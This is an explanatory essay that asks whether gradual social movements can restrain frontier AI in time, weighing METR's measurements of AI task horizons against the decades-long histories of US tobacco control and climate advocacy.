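# Decades-long social movements and the pace of AI progress

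## The argument and the two speeds it compares

A social movement is sustained collective action by people outside government to change policy, corporate conduct or accepted behaviour. Movements have restrained powerful industries before, but seldom quickly. In the United States, about 35 years passed between the official warning on smoking and the settlement that bound the cigarette companies. In the past few years, campaigners have sought comparable restraint on artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers release new frontier models every few months. Campaigners, researchers and legislators disagree over whether the slow methods that worked on older industries can work on AI.

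The worry that social movements are too slow for AI predates ChatGPT. In June 2022, Leong warned in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* that outreach programmes take time to bear fruit and lose much of their value if advanced AI arrives soon. Many readers objected that the useful moment might already have passed. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a member of the research group Social Change Lab wrote that by the time the public can see the risks clearly, it may be too late to act on them. By December 2026, the mismatch was a common theme in political reporting. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) contrasted the "incremental pace of legislating" in Congress with a technology that keeps moving.

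### What gradual advocacy involves

Insider advocacy means persuading decision-makers directly, as when a parent who wants a pedestrian crossing outside a school takes the accident figures to the council's traffic engineer. Outsider advocacy puts public pressure on the same people. If the engineer does nothing, thirty parents can stand at the kerb with placards and ring the local paper. Advocates of AI safety, who mostly worry about AI escaping human control or helping to cause mass harm, worked for years almost entirely as insiders. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes them taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and more recently turning to protests and hunger strikes as well.

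An incremental strategy seeks a large change through a long series of small wins, each of which makes the next easier. Cyclists who want a city centre free of through traffic may start by asking for one painted lane. The lane brings out more cyclists, who then come to meetings to support a second lane.

Norm change is a shift in what most people regard as acceptable. Dog owners in many towns once left the mess on the pavement without embarrassment, but most now carry bags, more because neighbours disapprove than because they might be fined. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a similar shift, in which campaigners make a pause in AI development politically plausible, even if governments end up choosing another policy.

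Gradual advocacy usually combines small wins with changing norms, and both take time because each step waits on the one before.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case against relying on gradual advocacy runs as follows.

1. Campaigns against entrenched industries took decades to restrain them.
2. Frontier AI changes substantially within months.
3. The choices that settle how AI turns out may fall within the next few years.
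4. Gradual advocacy on AI will move at roughly the speed of earlier campaigns.
5. So gradual movement strategies will arrive too late.

The conclusion follows only if advocacy keeps to its old speed, a premise that is easy to leave unstated and is itself a forecast by analogy with past campaigns. The claim about those campaigns is historical, and anyone can check it against dates. The claim that AI progress happens over months is partly a measurement of what has happened since about 2019 and partly an assumption that the trend will continue. The claim that the decisive choices will come within a few years is entirely a forecast. It presupposes an AI deadline, a date after which advocacy could no longer change the outcome, and people dispute both when that date falls and whether there is one.

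Fast AI progress can also make a campaign's demands obsolete. A policy lever is a point at which a government or company can act on AI, such as an export rule for chips or a duty to submit to audits. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that the useful levers keep changing as the technology does. His examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a compute threshold, a legal trigger set at an amount of computation used in training. He says a movement that had organised around a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) would now have an unworkable demand. This is partly because developers get more of a model's ability from work done after the main training run, and from computation spent while the model answers.

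This objection is strongest against demands that specify a number. A demand such as "Independent inspectors must test the models" does not become outdated when training methods change. PauseAI, a campaign group whose central demand is a halt to frontier development, answers that people organise around the pause, and that the constituency they form is useful to any serious safety policy. To the complaint that nobody can build such a movement in time, the group replies that it has already done a good share of the work on very little money.

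### How fast frontier AI changes

The most widely cited measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. In its usual form the curve is

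$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $p(t)$ the chance of success and $\beta$ the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It is a measure of difficulty, and it does not tell anyone how long an agent can work unattended. Nor does it mean a coin-toss on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

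Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024; three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it doubled about every seven months. Over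 the two years of a single Congress, a seven-month doubling time multiplies task length by about 11, and a 3.6-month one by about 100.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative. By November the horizon was roughly a working week, or about 40 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

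The best models have also become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR published its first horizons in March 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and by early March Cotra, who works there, described that set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost everything in it. On 8 May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had reached its ceiling 14 months after the first publication, even though METR had enlarged it once. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI methods, objects that the ceiling exists only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human times for them are estimates.

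All these figures describe work that a computer can check. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

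Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents the sharpest challenge. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI, he finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A fixed gap would not support the slow view, since a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because real-world horizons at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

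OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a quite different picture. It reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. METR's curve helps to reconcile the two accounts. If the curve is drawn through each month's two results, placed at three and six hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 55 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. This calculation is crude, because it uses only two points a month and the 80% figures lie well below the shortest tasks it includes. Still, it suggests that agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

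Which of these speeds matters depends on the harm. An attacker who can try a break-in a hundred times does not need 80% reliability, and a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. A company that wants to hand over its research programme to AI also needs dependability and judgment. The premise that AI changes within months is therefore well supported for coding and hacking, but much less so for work where people must decide what counts as good.

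AI may also be speeding up its own development, in which case future progress would be faster than the past trend suggests. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

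### Whether there are only a few years

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect extreme risks to be a few years away, and a minority warn about 2027. Many people outside that small group dispute the premises. The forecast could be wrong if capable systems arrive much later, or if no single moment is decisive and rules adopted afterwards still help. It could also be wrong if the decisive choices have already been made, as Leong's critics suspected.

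A movement's campaign may also affect its deadline. In December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. A movement that won a pause early would gain the years that gradual work requires. But it would first have to win its largest demand at the faster speed, which movements cannot do, according to the argument.

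Some movements grow faster than others, though. Social Change Lab argues in Waging Nonviolence that movements can grow rapidly when conditions are right, and that a shocking event mostly amplifies groups that already exist. On this account, the slow work comes first and has its effect during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans already said AI was developing too fast. That figure doesn't show salience, which is how much the issue counts when people vote or act, and legislators respond to salience as well as opinion.

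### Four dates for every campaign

Whether a campaign took decades depends on when the count starts and stops. The climate movement spent decades on grassroots work and scientific warnings. But it got the British Parliament to adopt the language of "climate emergency" about a year after Greta Thunberg first protested alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018. Both figures are accurate, though the shorter one starts late in the movement and stops at a declaration that didn't require anyone to act.

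Four dates, taken the same way in each case, make campaigns comparable:

- the authoritative warning, when a body with recognised standing told the public or the government of the harm;
- the first binding rule, meaning a law, treaty, court order or settlement that someone can enforce, as against a voluntary pledge;
- the main restraint on the industry, the measure that did most to limit what companies could do;
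- the first measured effect, when data showed that the harm, or the conduct behind it, had begun to fall.

Measuring from the warning excludes the years when a few specialists suspected a problem but nobody had yet asked for a rule. It also keeps a campaign from looking quick only because its mass protests came late. Historians can still reasonably disagree about which restraint was the main one.

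The gap between warning and first rule indicates how soon a government can act at all, while the gap between first rule and main restraint is closer to a measure of how long an industry can resist restraint. Someone who thinks an early, partial rule on AI would help should look at the shorter gap. If only a full restraint counts, the longer gap is the relevant comparison, and the argument from speed is stronger. Campaigns that never won a restraint have no date for one, so an average drawn from successes, such as the 25 years sometimes given for big policy wins, doesn't show the odds of winning.

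## Tobacco control in the United States

People who say it takes decades to restrain an industry usually have the campaign against smoking in mind. When the federal government issued its warning in January 1964, about 40% of American adults smoked, including in offices, hospitals and aeroplanes. By 2021, 11.5% smoked. The campaign's progress was very uneven. Congress passed its first law in response within 18 months of the warning, while smokers who sued the companies collected nothing for more than 30 years.

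### The evidence and the industry's answer, 1950 to 1964

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, suggested in 1939 that smoking was causing the rise in lung cancer. Several case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not, provided solid evidence in 1950. Other researchers then followed large groups over time. In June 1954 the American Cancer Society announced that, among 180,000 older men, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers. These figures come from *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), an official history from the office of the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health.

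In December 1953 the heads of the tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement promising that they cared about public health. It ran in 448 newspapers with a combined circulation of 43 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). An unknown writer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the companies paid academics to create a scientific controversy, and that the resulting uncertainty undercut regulation.

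Doubt was easy to spread because the science was new. Nobody could run a trial that assigned people to smoke for 30 years, and researchers had no agreed rules for inferring a cause from observation alone. The industry insisted that statistics could never prove the link and that scientists must first explain how smoke produces cancer. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed it. A 1966 Harris poll, with a differently worded question, found that 40% thought smoking was a major cause. Consumption fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose every year until 1963.

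The seven-year delay between Surgeon General Leroy Burney's first statement on smoking, in 1957, and the famous Surgeon General's report of 1964 resulted at least as much from officials' narrow view of government's job as from the industry's campaign. Burney accepted the evidence, but he chose to send his 1957 and 1959 statements to medical journals and state health officers, and he told Congress that the Public Health Service should not go "all out on a campaign". The public hardly noticed the statements.

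His successor, Luther Terry, set up a committee in 1962 at President Kennedy's request. Terry drew ten members from a list of about 150 scientists. He excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and let the medical associations and the industry's Tobacco Institute strike names from the list. On 11 January 1964, he presented the findings to about 200 reporters. The committee had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the hazard warranted "appropriate remedial action", which it did not specify. Terry had planned a second stage to recommend measures, but it never fully materialised. The campaign therefore began with an authoritative finding and no agreed demand.

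### A warning label and an advertising ban

Congress acted first, with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of July 1965, which required every packet to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." In return, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, could take no new action on cigarette advertisements for four years. The act also stopped states from requiring their own health warnings on packets, and in 1969 Congress extended that bar to state rules on cigarette advertising. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, and the AI industry has since sought it against state AI laws. Observers at the time thought the companies had accepted the label to avoid other regulation.

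The lack of legal authority was also partly self-imposed. Proposals in 1964 and 1965 would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco, but federal health officials rejected them as impractical and unacceptable to the public. The American Medical Association opposed even the warning labels. It needed southern members of Congress, many from tobacco-growing states, as allies against Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. It took more than two decades to adopt a clear position on smoking.

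The Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to give time to both sides of a controversial question. In 1967 the lawyer John Banzhaf found a quicker way by petitioning the commission to apply the doctrine to cigarette commercials. The commission agreed, and in 1968 the three big networks broadcast 1,300 antismoking messages. Consumption per adult fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. The messages may not account for the whole fall, but it was the first sustained decline after Terry's report.

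Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971, seven years after Terry's press conference. For four of those years, the FTC had been barred from acting on cigarette advertising. The ban also ended broadcasters' duty to carry antismoking messages, and consumption rose once these went off the air. In the short run, the free airtime Banzhaf had won reduced smoking more than the ban did. The companies moved their advertising into print, and their spending on magazine advertisements grew from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. A later study of 22 years of magazines found that a sample of major titles cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% after the ban.

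### Non-smokers and clean air

Until the early 1970s, officials treated smoking as a private choice that people needed better information to make. Local groups such as Group Against Smoking Pollution then began to campaign for nonsmokers. They borrowed their language from the civil rights and environmental movements and claimed a right to breathe clean air. In 1973 federal regulators required airlines to seat smokers separately, and Arizona restricted smoking in some public places. Connecticut restricted smoking in restaurants in 1974, and Minnesota required no-smoking zones in buildings open to the public in 1975. In 1977 Berkeley, California, became the first city to limit smoking in restaurants.

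These legislators had no proof that second-hand smoke caused disease. In 1972 the Surgeon General's scientists still described its risks as unknown, and the first major study linking it to lung cancer appeared in 1981. The early laws rested on annoyance and a sense that bystanders had not agreed to the smoke. In a survey published in 1973, 58% of men and 72% of women who had never smoked wanted smoking allowed in fewer places. Changing norms therefore produced binding rules roughly a decade before the science did. But these rules were mild, and most divided a room into smoking and non-smoking sections that shared the same air.

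In 1986 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop published a report concluding that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and that separate sections for smokers do not eliminate the exposure. Between 1985 and 1988 the number of communities with smoking restrictions almost quadrupled, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988 and extended the ban in 1990 to flights of up to six hours, which covered nearly all domestic flights.

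The industry slowed this process. Landman and Glantz (2009) found that Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, used a strategy it called "sand in the gears" to delay the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, to December 1992. Full bans took longer. According to *Stuck in Neutral*, a study of state policies, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law in 2000, but 26 states and the District of Columbia did by the end of 2014.

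### Three hundred lost lawsuits and a four-year victory

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. They had filed more than 300 suits by 1988, and none ended in a payment of damages, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The companies argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them, and they made each case ruinously expensive.

Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, brought a suit in 1983 that took about ten years and went to the Supreme Court. A jury awarded $400,000, but an appeal court overturned the award. According to the legal encyclopedia on vLex, the case cost the companies $40 million and the three law firms on her side $6.2 million, and those firms could not afford a retrial. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that federal labelling law blocked many of the claims smokers could make under state law, so the modest label that Congress had required protected the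 companies from people who said they had not been warned properly.

Addiction complicated these cases because it weakened the argument that smokers freely chose to smoke. Terry's committee had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, because it relied on a definition that required severe physical withdrawal. Organised research on nicotine dependence began only in the 1970s, and in 1988 Koop declared cigarettes addictive in the same way as heroin and cocaine.

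Cipollone's lawyers had lost money on the case, but they had won a court order forcing the industry to release thousands of pages of confidential documents. In 1994 an anonymous source sent thousands more pages, from Brown & Williamson, to Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers published the first analysis of internal documents in 1995. The documents showed that the companies had long known their products caused cancer and addiction, so lawyers could now use them as evidence of deception.

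The plaintiffs also changed. Mississippi sued in May 1994 to recover the public money it had spent treating sick smokers, and nearly every state eventually joined the litigation, as *Tobacco Litigation Trials* recounts. The industry's old defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, did not fit a claim brought by a state. According to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*, the states also solved the problem of expense by hiring private lawyers who paid the costs themselves and stood to lose that money if the suits failed. Four and a half years after Mississippi sued, the industry settled with 46 states. Mississippi and three others had already settled separately.

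The short final stage built on the long one before it. The states' claim for medical costs did not require the leaked papers, and perhaps someone could have tried it earlier, but without evidence of deception it would have been a much weaker case against defendants who had never paid. Individual smokers also did better in court after 1994. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005, according to *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*, although only seven had received their money by the end of that period.

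### The settlement and the 2009 law

The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 required tobacco companies to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. It banned cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising, and dissolved three industry bodies, including the successor to the industry's 1954 research committee.

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement was a reduced version of a deal that the states and the tobacco companies had reached in June 1997. The earlier deal needed an act of Congress, and Senator John McCain turned it into a bill in 1998, but the bill failed. According to the Surgeon General's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, the bill would have reserved $2.5 billion a year for preventing and treating tobacco use, fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten, and given the FDA broad powers over how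 companies make and market tobacco products.

The negotiators got a settlement within months by giving up the parts that needed legislation. The drawbacks of that choice became clear later. The ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* found that the companies had by then paid $61 billion and that the states had spent less than 8% of it on anti-smoking work. Most of the rest went to ordinary spending and tax cuts. Philip Morris earned $4.5 billion in 2005, 36% more than in 1997.

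The FDA did not gain authority over tobacco for another 11 years. It had claimed that authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) uses internal documents to show that the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds secretly created a coalition called "Get Government Off Our Back" in 1994 to fight federal regulation. Congress granted the authority in 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which used language from the failed McCain bill. Health officials had first turned the idea down 45 years earlier.

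### Smoking rates, lives saved and lives lost

Surveys put adult smoking at 42% in 1965, 23.2% in 2000, 16.8% in 2014 and 11.5% in 2021. About 19 of the 30 percentage points of decline came before 2000. If the 1998 tobacco settlement had been the turning point, smoking should have fallen faster soon afterwards. It fell by about 0.54 percentage points a year between 1965 and 2000 and about 0.56 points a year between 2000 and 2021, though the proportional decline roughly doubled, from 1.7% to 3.3% a year. Taxes, prices and smoke-free laws also increased in the later period, and their effects cannot be separated from the settlement's using these figures alone.

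*Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-related Premature Deaths* (Holford, Meza and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs Americans' smoking histories by year of birth and compares actual deaths with those expected if tobacco control had never begun. It estimates that tobacco control prevented 8.0 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012 (range 7.4 to 8.3 million), and that the people saved gained nearly 20 years of life each on average. Smoking killed 17.7 million people over the same period. The share of expected early deaths that tobacco control prevented rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% in 2004 to 2012, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014).

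The effect of delay is harder to estimate because it requires a guess about how fast the country could have moved. *Impact of Reduced Tobacco Smoking on Lung Cancer Mortality* (Moolgavkar, Holford and colleagues, 2012) includes the extreme case, in which every smoker quit in 1965 and nobody smoked afterward. Six research groups separately modeled lung cancer deaths from 1975 to 2000 under that scenario, under no tobacco control, and under what actually happened. Actual tobacco control prevented about 796,000 deaths. The complete stop would have prevented about 2.5 million, so roughly 1.7 million people died of lung cancer who would not have if all smoking had ended in 1965.

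That figure is an upper limit on the lung cancer deaths caused by delay over those years, since no law could have made 42% of adults stop smoking overnight. It leaves out deaths from heart disease and other diseases that smoking causes. It also counts every change in smoking since the mid-1950s as an effect of tobacco control, even when people quit because of something they read in a newspaper, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.7 million people faster action by Congress would have saved.

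### Testing the 35-year figure

The warning on tobacco came in January 1964, the first binding rule in July 1965 and the main restraint in November 1998. The first measured effect is harder to date. Consumption fell in 1964 and from 1967 to 1970, and it has fallen in every year on record since 1973. If the date is 1973, when the lasting decline began, the effect came nine years after the warning and 25 years before the main restraint.

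The usual figure of 35 years covers the time from the warning to the settlement. Other start and end points are defensible and change the figure considerably.

| Counting from | To the 1965 label law | To the 1998 settlement | To the 2009 FDA law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solid studies, 1950 | 15 years | 48 years | 59 years |
| Burney's first statement, 1957 | 8 years | 41 years | 52 years |
| Terry's report, January 1964 | 18 months | 35 years | 45 years |

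If FDA authority is regarded as the real restraint, because it lets a regulator control the product itself, the figure is 45 years. Counting Burney's 1957 statement as an authoritative warning adds seven years. The 35-year figure is reasonable as an estimate of how long the companies avoided a costly nationwide restraint, but misleading as an estimate of how long the campaign took to have any effect.

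The individual steps were much quicker. Terry's committee took under two years, the label law took 18 months, and Banzhaf's petition put anti-smoking messages on the air in about a year. Congress restricted smoking on flights two years after Koop's report. The states' litigation took four and a half years. The long delays came between these steps, when officials had no mandate, the courts kept ruling for the companies, or Congress had just passed a weak law and turned to other matters.

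### Which delays were peculiar to tobacco

Tobacco control took decades partly because lung cancer rates follow smoking rates by an estimated 20 to 25 years. This lag delayed both the discovery of the harm and the visible benefits of reducing it. For example, *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* estimates that policies governments adopted between 1993 and 2017 had prevented about 436,000 deaths by 2017, and projects 7.5 million by 2067. Efforts to control a product that causes harm quickly would not face this delay.

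Addiction was also unusual, though not unique. It kept people buying a product they wanted to give up, so the companies kept earning money from them long after most customers believed the warnings. The scientific argument about causes largely did not need to be repeated, because Terry's committee wrote down criteria for judging observational evidence that later investigators could reuse. The alliance between doctors and tobacco-state politicians was specific to that period.

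Other delays would also slow a campaign against almost any rich industry. The clearest example is manufactured doubt, which the tobacco companies did not invent. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar industry founded a research body in 1943, 11 years before the cigarette makers founded theirs, and the cigarette makers then hired the sugar body's first scientific director. *The science of spin* documents similar tactics by asbestos companies, opioid manufacturers and the National Football League. Industries can also delay regulation with voluntary promises. A 1989 planning document written for a British tobacco company showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them partly to avoid binding rules. An industry can usually outspend its opponents in court, and a regulator without a mandate has to wait for legislators to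 grant one.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demands for more evidence now delay AI policy as they once delayed tobacco control. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and compare him to members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024 on similar grounds. Similar wording doesn't show that the motives are the same. Smokers were already dying in large numbers when tobacco companies called for more research, whereas the worst harms feared from AI are still forecasts, and a legislator can sincerely doubt them. Casper and his co-authors accept that policy needs evidence, and propose that governments start with rules that produce it, such as requiring companies to document risks. In the tobacco case, opponents couldn't read what the companies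 knew until the 1990s.

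## Climate advocacy since 1988

Fossil fuel companies have never faced a restraint worldwide comparable to the tobacco settlement, although the official warning on climate is now 38 years old. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the recent warming was not a chance variation. Later that year two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science for governments.

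The UN climate convention of 1992 committed rich countries only to aim at returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–12. It set no limits for developing countries, and the US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty on those terms. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect without the United States in February 2005.

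If the Kyoto Protocol counts as the first binding rule, it came nearly 17 years after the 1988 warning, compared with 18 months for the cigarette label. But one willing government could act within two years, as Finland did in 1990 when it taxed carbon at a very low rate. Most of the delay came from needing many governments to agree.

### The insider bill of 2009–10

Under cap and trade, a government sets a ceiling on total emissions, issues permits up to that amount and lets companies trade them. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to those that cannot, and the government lowers the ceiling over time. The European Union opened such a market in 2005. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories it covered had roughly halved, partly because renewable power had become cheap.

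In the United States, business executives and the leaders of large environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) in 2007 to win a cap-and-trade law. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), they relied on companies to bring in Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states reliably voted against carbon limits. Prospects looked good, as both major-party presidential candidates in 2008 supported cap and trade, including John McCain, whose tobacco bill had failed ten years earlier. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212.

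That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted members of Congress at local meetings, while opponents bought advertising aimed at senators. McCain and other Republicans withdrew their support. In July 2010 the Senate leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a climate bill because no version could get near the 60 votes he needed.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames the climate bill's failure on a strategy of bargaining among insiders when Republican politicians had strong reasons to refuse any bargain. She compares the bill with Obama's health reform, which passed the same Congress during the same recession. Health reformers had invested in a national coalition, while climate reformers had invested in deals and media advertisements. She argues that the climate bill's opponents didn't need to persuade the public because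 they had enough influence within the Republican Party to block it. She concludes that "insider politics cannot carry the day on its own".

Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a book on the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups in USCAP, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the problem was "execution, not strategy". The campaigners had always wanted outside pressure too, and they recruited unions, veterans and faith groups, but none of those alliances became as strong as the one with business. He credited USCAP with getting the bill through the House, and blamed its defeat partly on Obama, who put health care first, and on oil companies, which began fighting it in earnest that summer. Obama's priorities weaken the comparison with health reform, because the two bills differed in presidential backing as well as grassroots support.

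Other critics doubt that anyone could have organised enough pressure. Roberts (2010), in *Is Cap and Trade To Blame*, argued that climate harms are mostly distant in time and place while the costs of action are immediate, so campaigners could not use the methods of the civil rights movement. They would have needed a credible electoral threat in states such as Nebraska and West Virginia. The Daily Beast's *Why did cap and trade fail?* gives a simpler explanation, that deep carbon cuts are painful and voters resisted the price. It notes that belief in human-caused warming fell in 2009 even among Democrats, though less sharply.

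Skocpol and Pooley agree that outside pressure was missing when it was needed in the Senate, but they disagree about whether campaigners could have built it. Pooley says the opening after the 2008 election left no time for a traditional grassroots movement, and that conditions in the states weren't ripe for one anyway. If he is right, the case is discouraging for a campaign on a short timetable, because the policy window lasted about 18 months and a movement had to exist before it opened.

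### Paris, the school strikes and a law that lasted three years

After a UN summit in Copenhagen failed in 2009, negotiators stopped trying to impose emissions limits on countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and reports on it, with no penalty for missing it. This made the agreement easy to join and to leave. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

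Within about a year of Thunberg's 2018 protest, millions of students were striking worldwide, and Extinction Rebellion, a British group that used mass civil disobedience, was blocking roads in central London. In June 2019 Britain wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law. The protests may have made the decision easier, but ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target before the London protests began, and a 2008 act already provided the legal framework.

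The largest American win came in August 2022. The Inflation Reduction Act subsidised clean power, electric cars and factories instead of putting a price on carbon. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, puts the law's likely federal spending at hundreds of billions to a trillion dollars. The essay credits decades of work that had prepared the public for large-scale action, and organisations that had spent years designing policies and earning politicians' trust. By this account, the work that failed in 2010 helped the 2022 law pass.

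But the act passed the Senate 51–50, with no Republican votes, through a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal much of it, again by 51–50. The repeal ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms could qualify only if developers began building by early July 2026 or finished by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and grid batteries largely survived.

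Pooley wrote in 2013 that no landmark environmental law had ever passed without support from both parties. The 2022 act showed that Congress could pass one without it, but the act's repeal less than three years later suggests why that support is worth having. The factories and power stations that companies had already built under the law remain.

### Emissions and diplomacy at the end of 2026

Global carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions are still rising. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a record 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Emissions from fossil fuels and cement should fall by 0.4%, but emissions from burning peat and damaged forests rose by more. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) puts the change in fossil emissions between a 1.5% fall and a 0.6% rise, and attributes the likely dip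 largely to the Iran conflict, which closed the strait of Hormuz and cut oil use.

The remaining budget for keeping warming to 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes of CO2, less than four years of emissions at the present rate. *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), a German news agency report, cites UN calculations that emissions would have to fall 18% from 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Countries' planned measures would cut them by at most 8% by 2030 and 15% by 2035.

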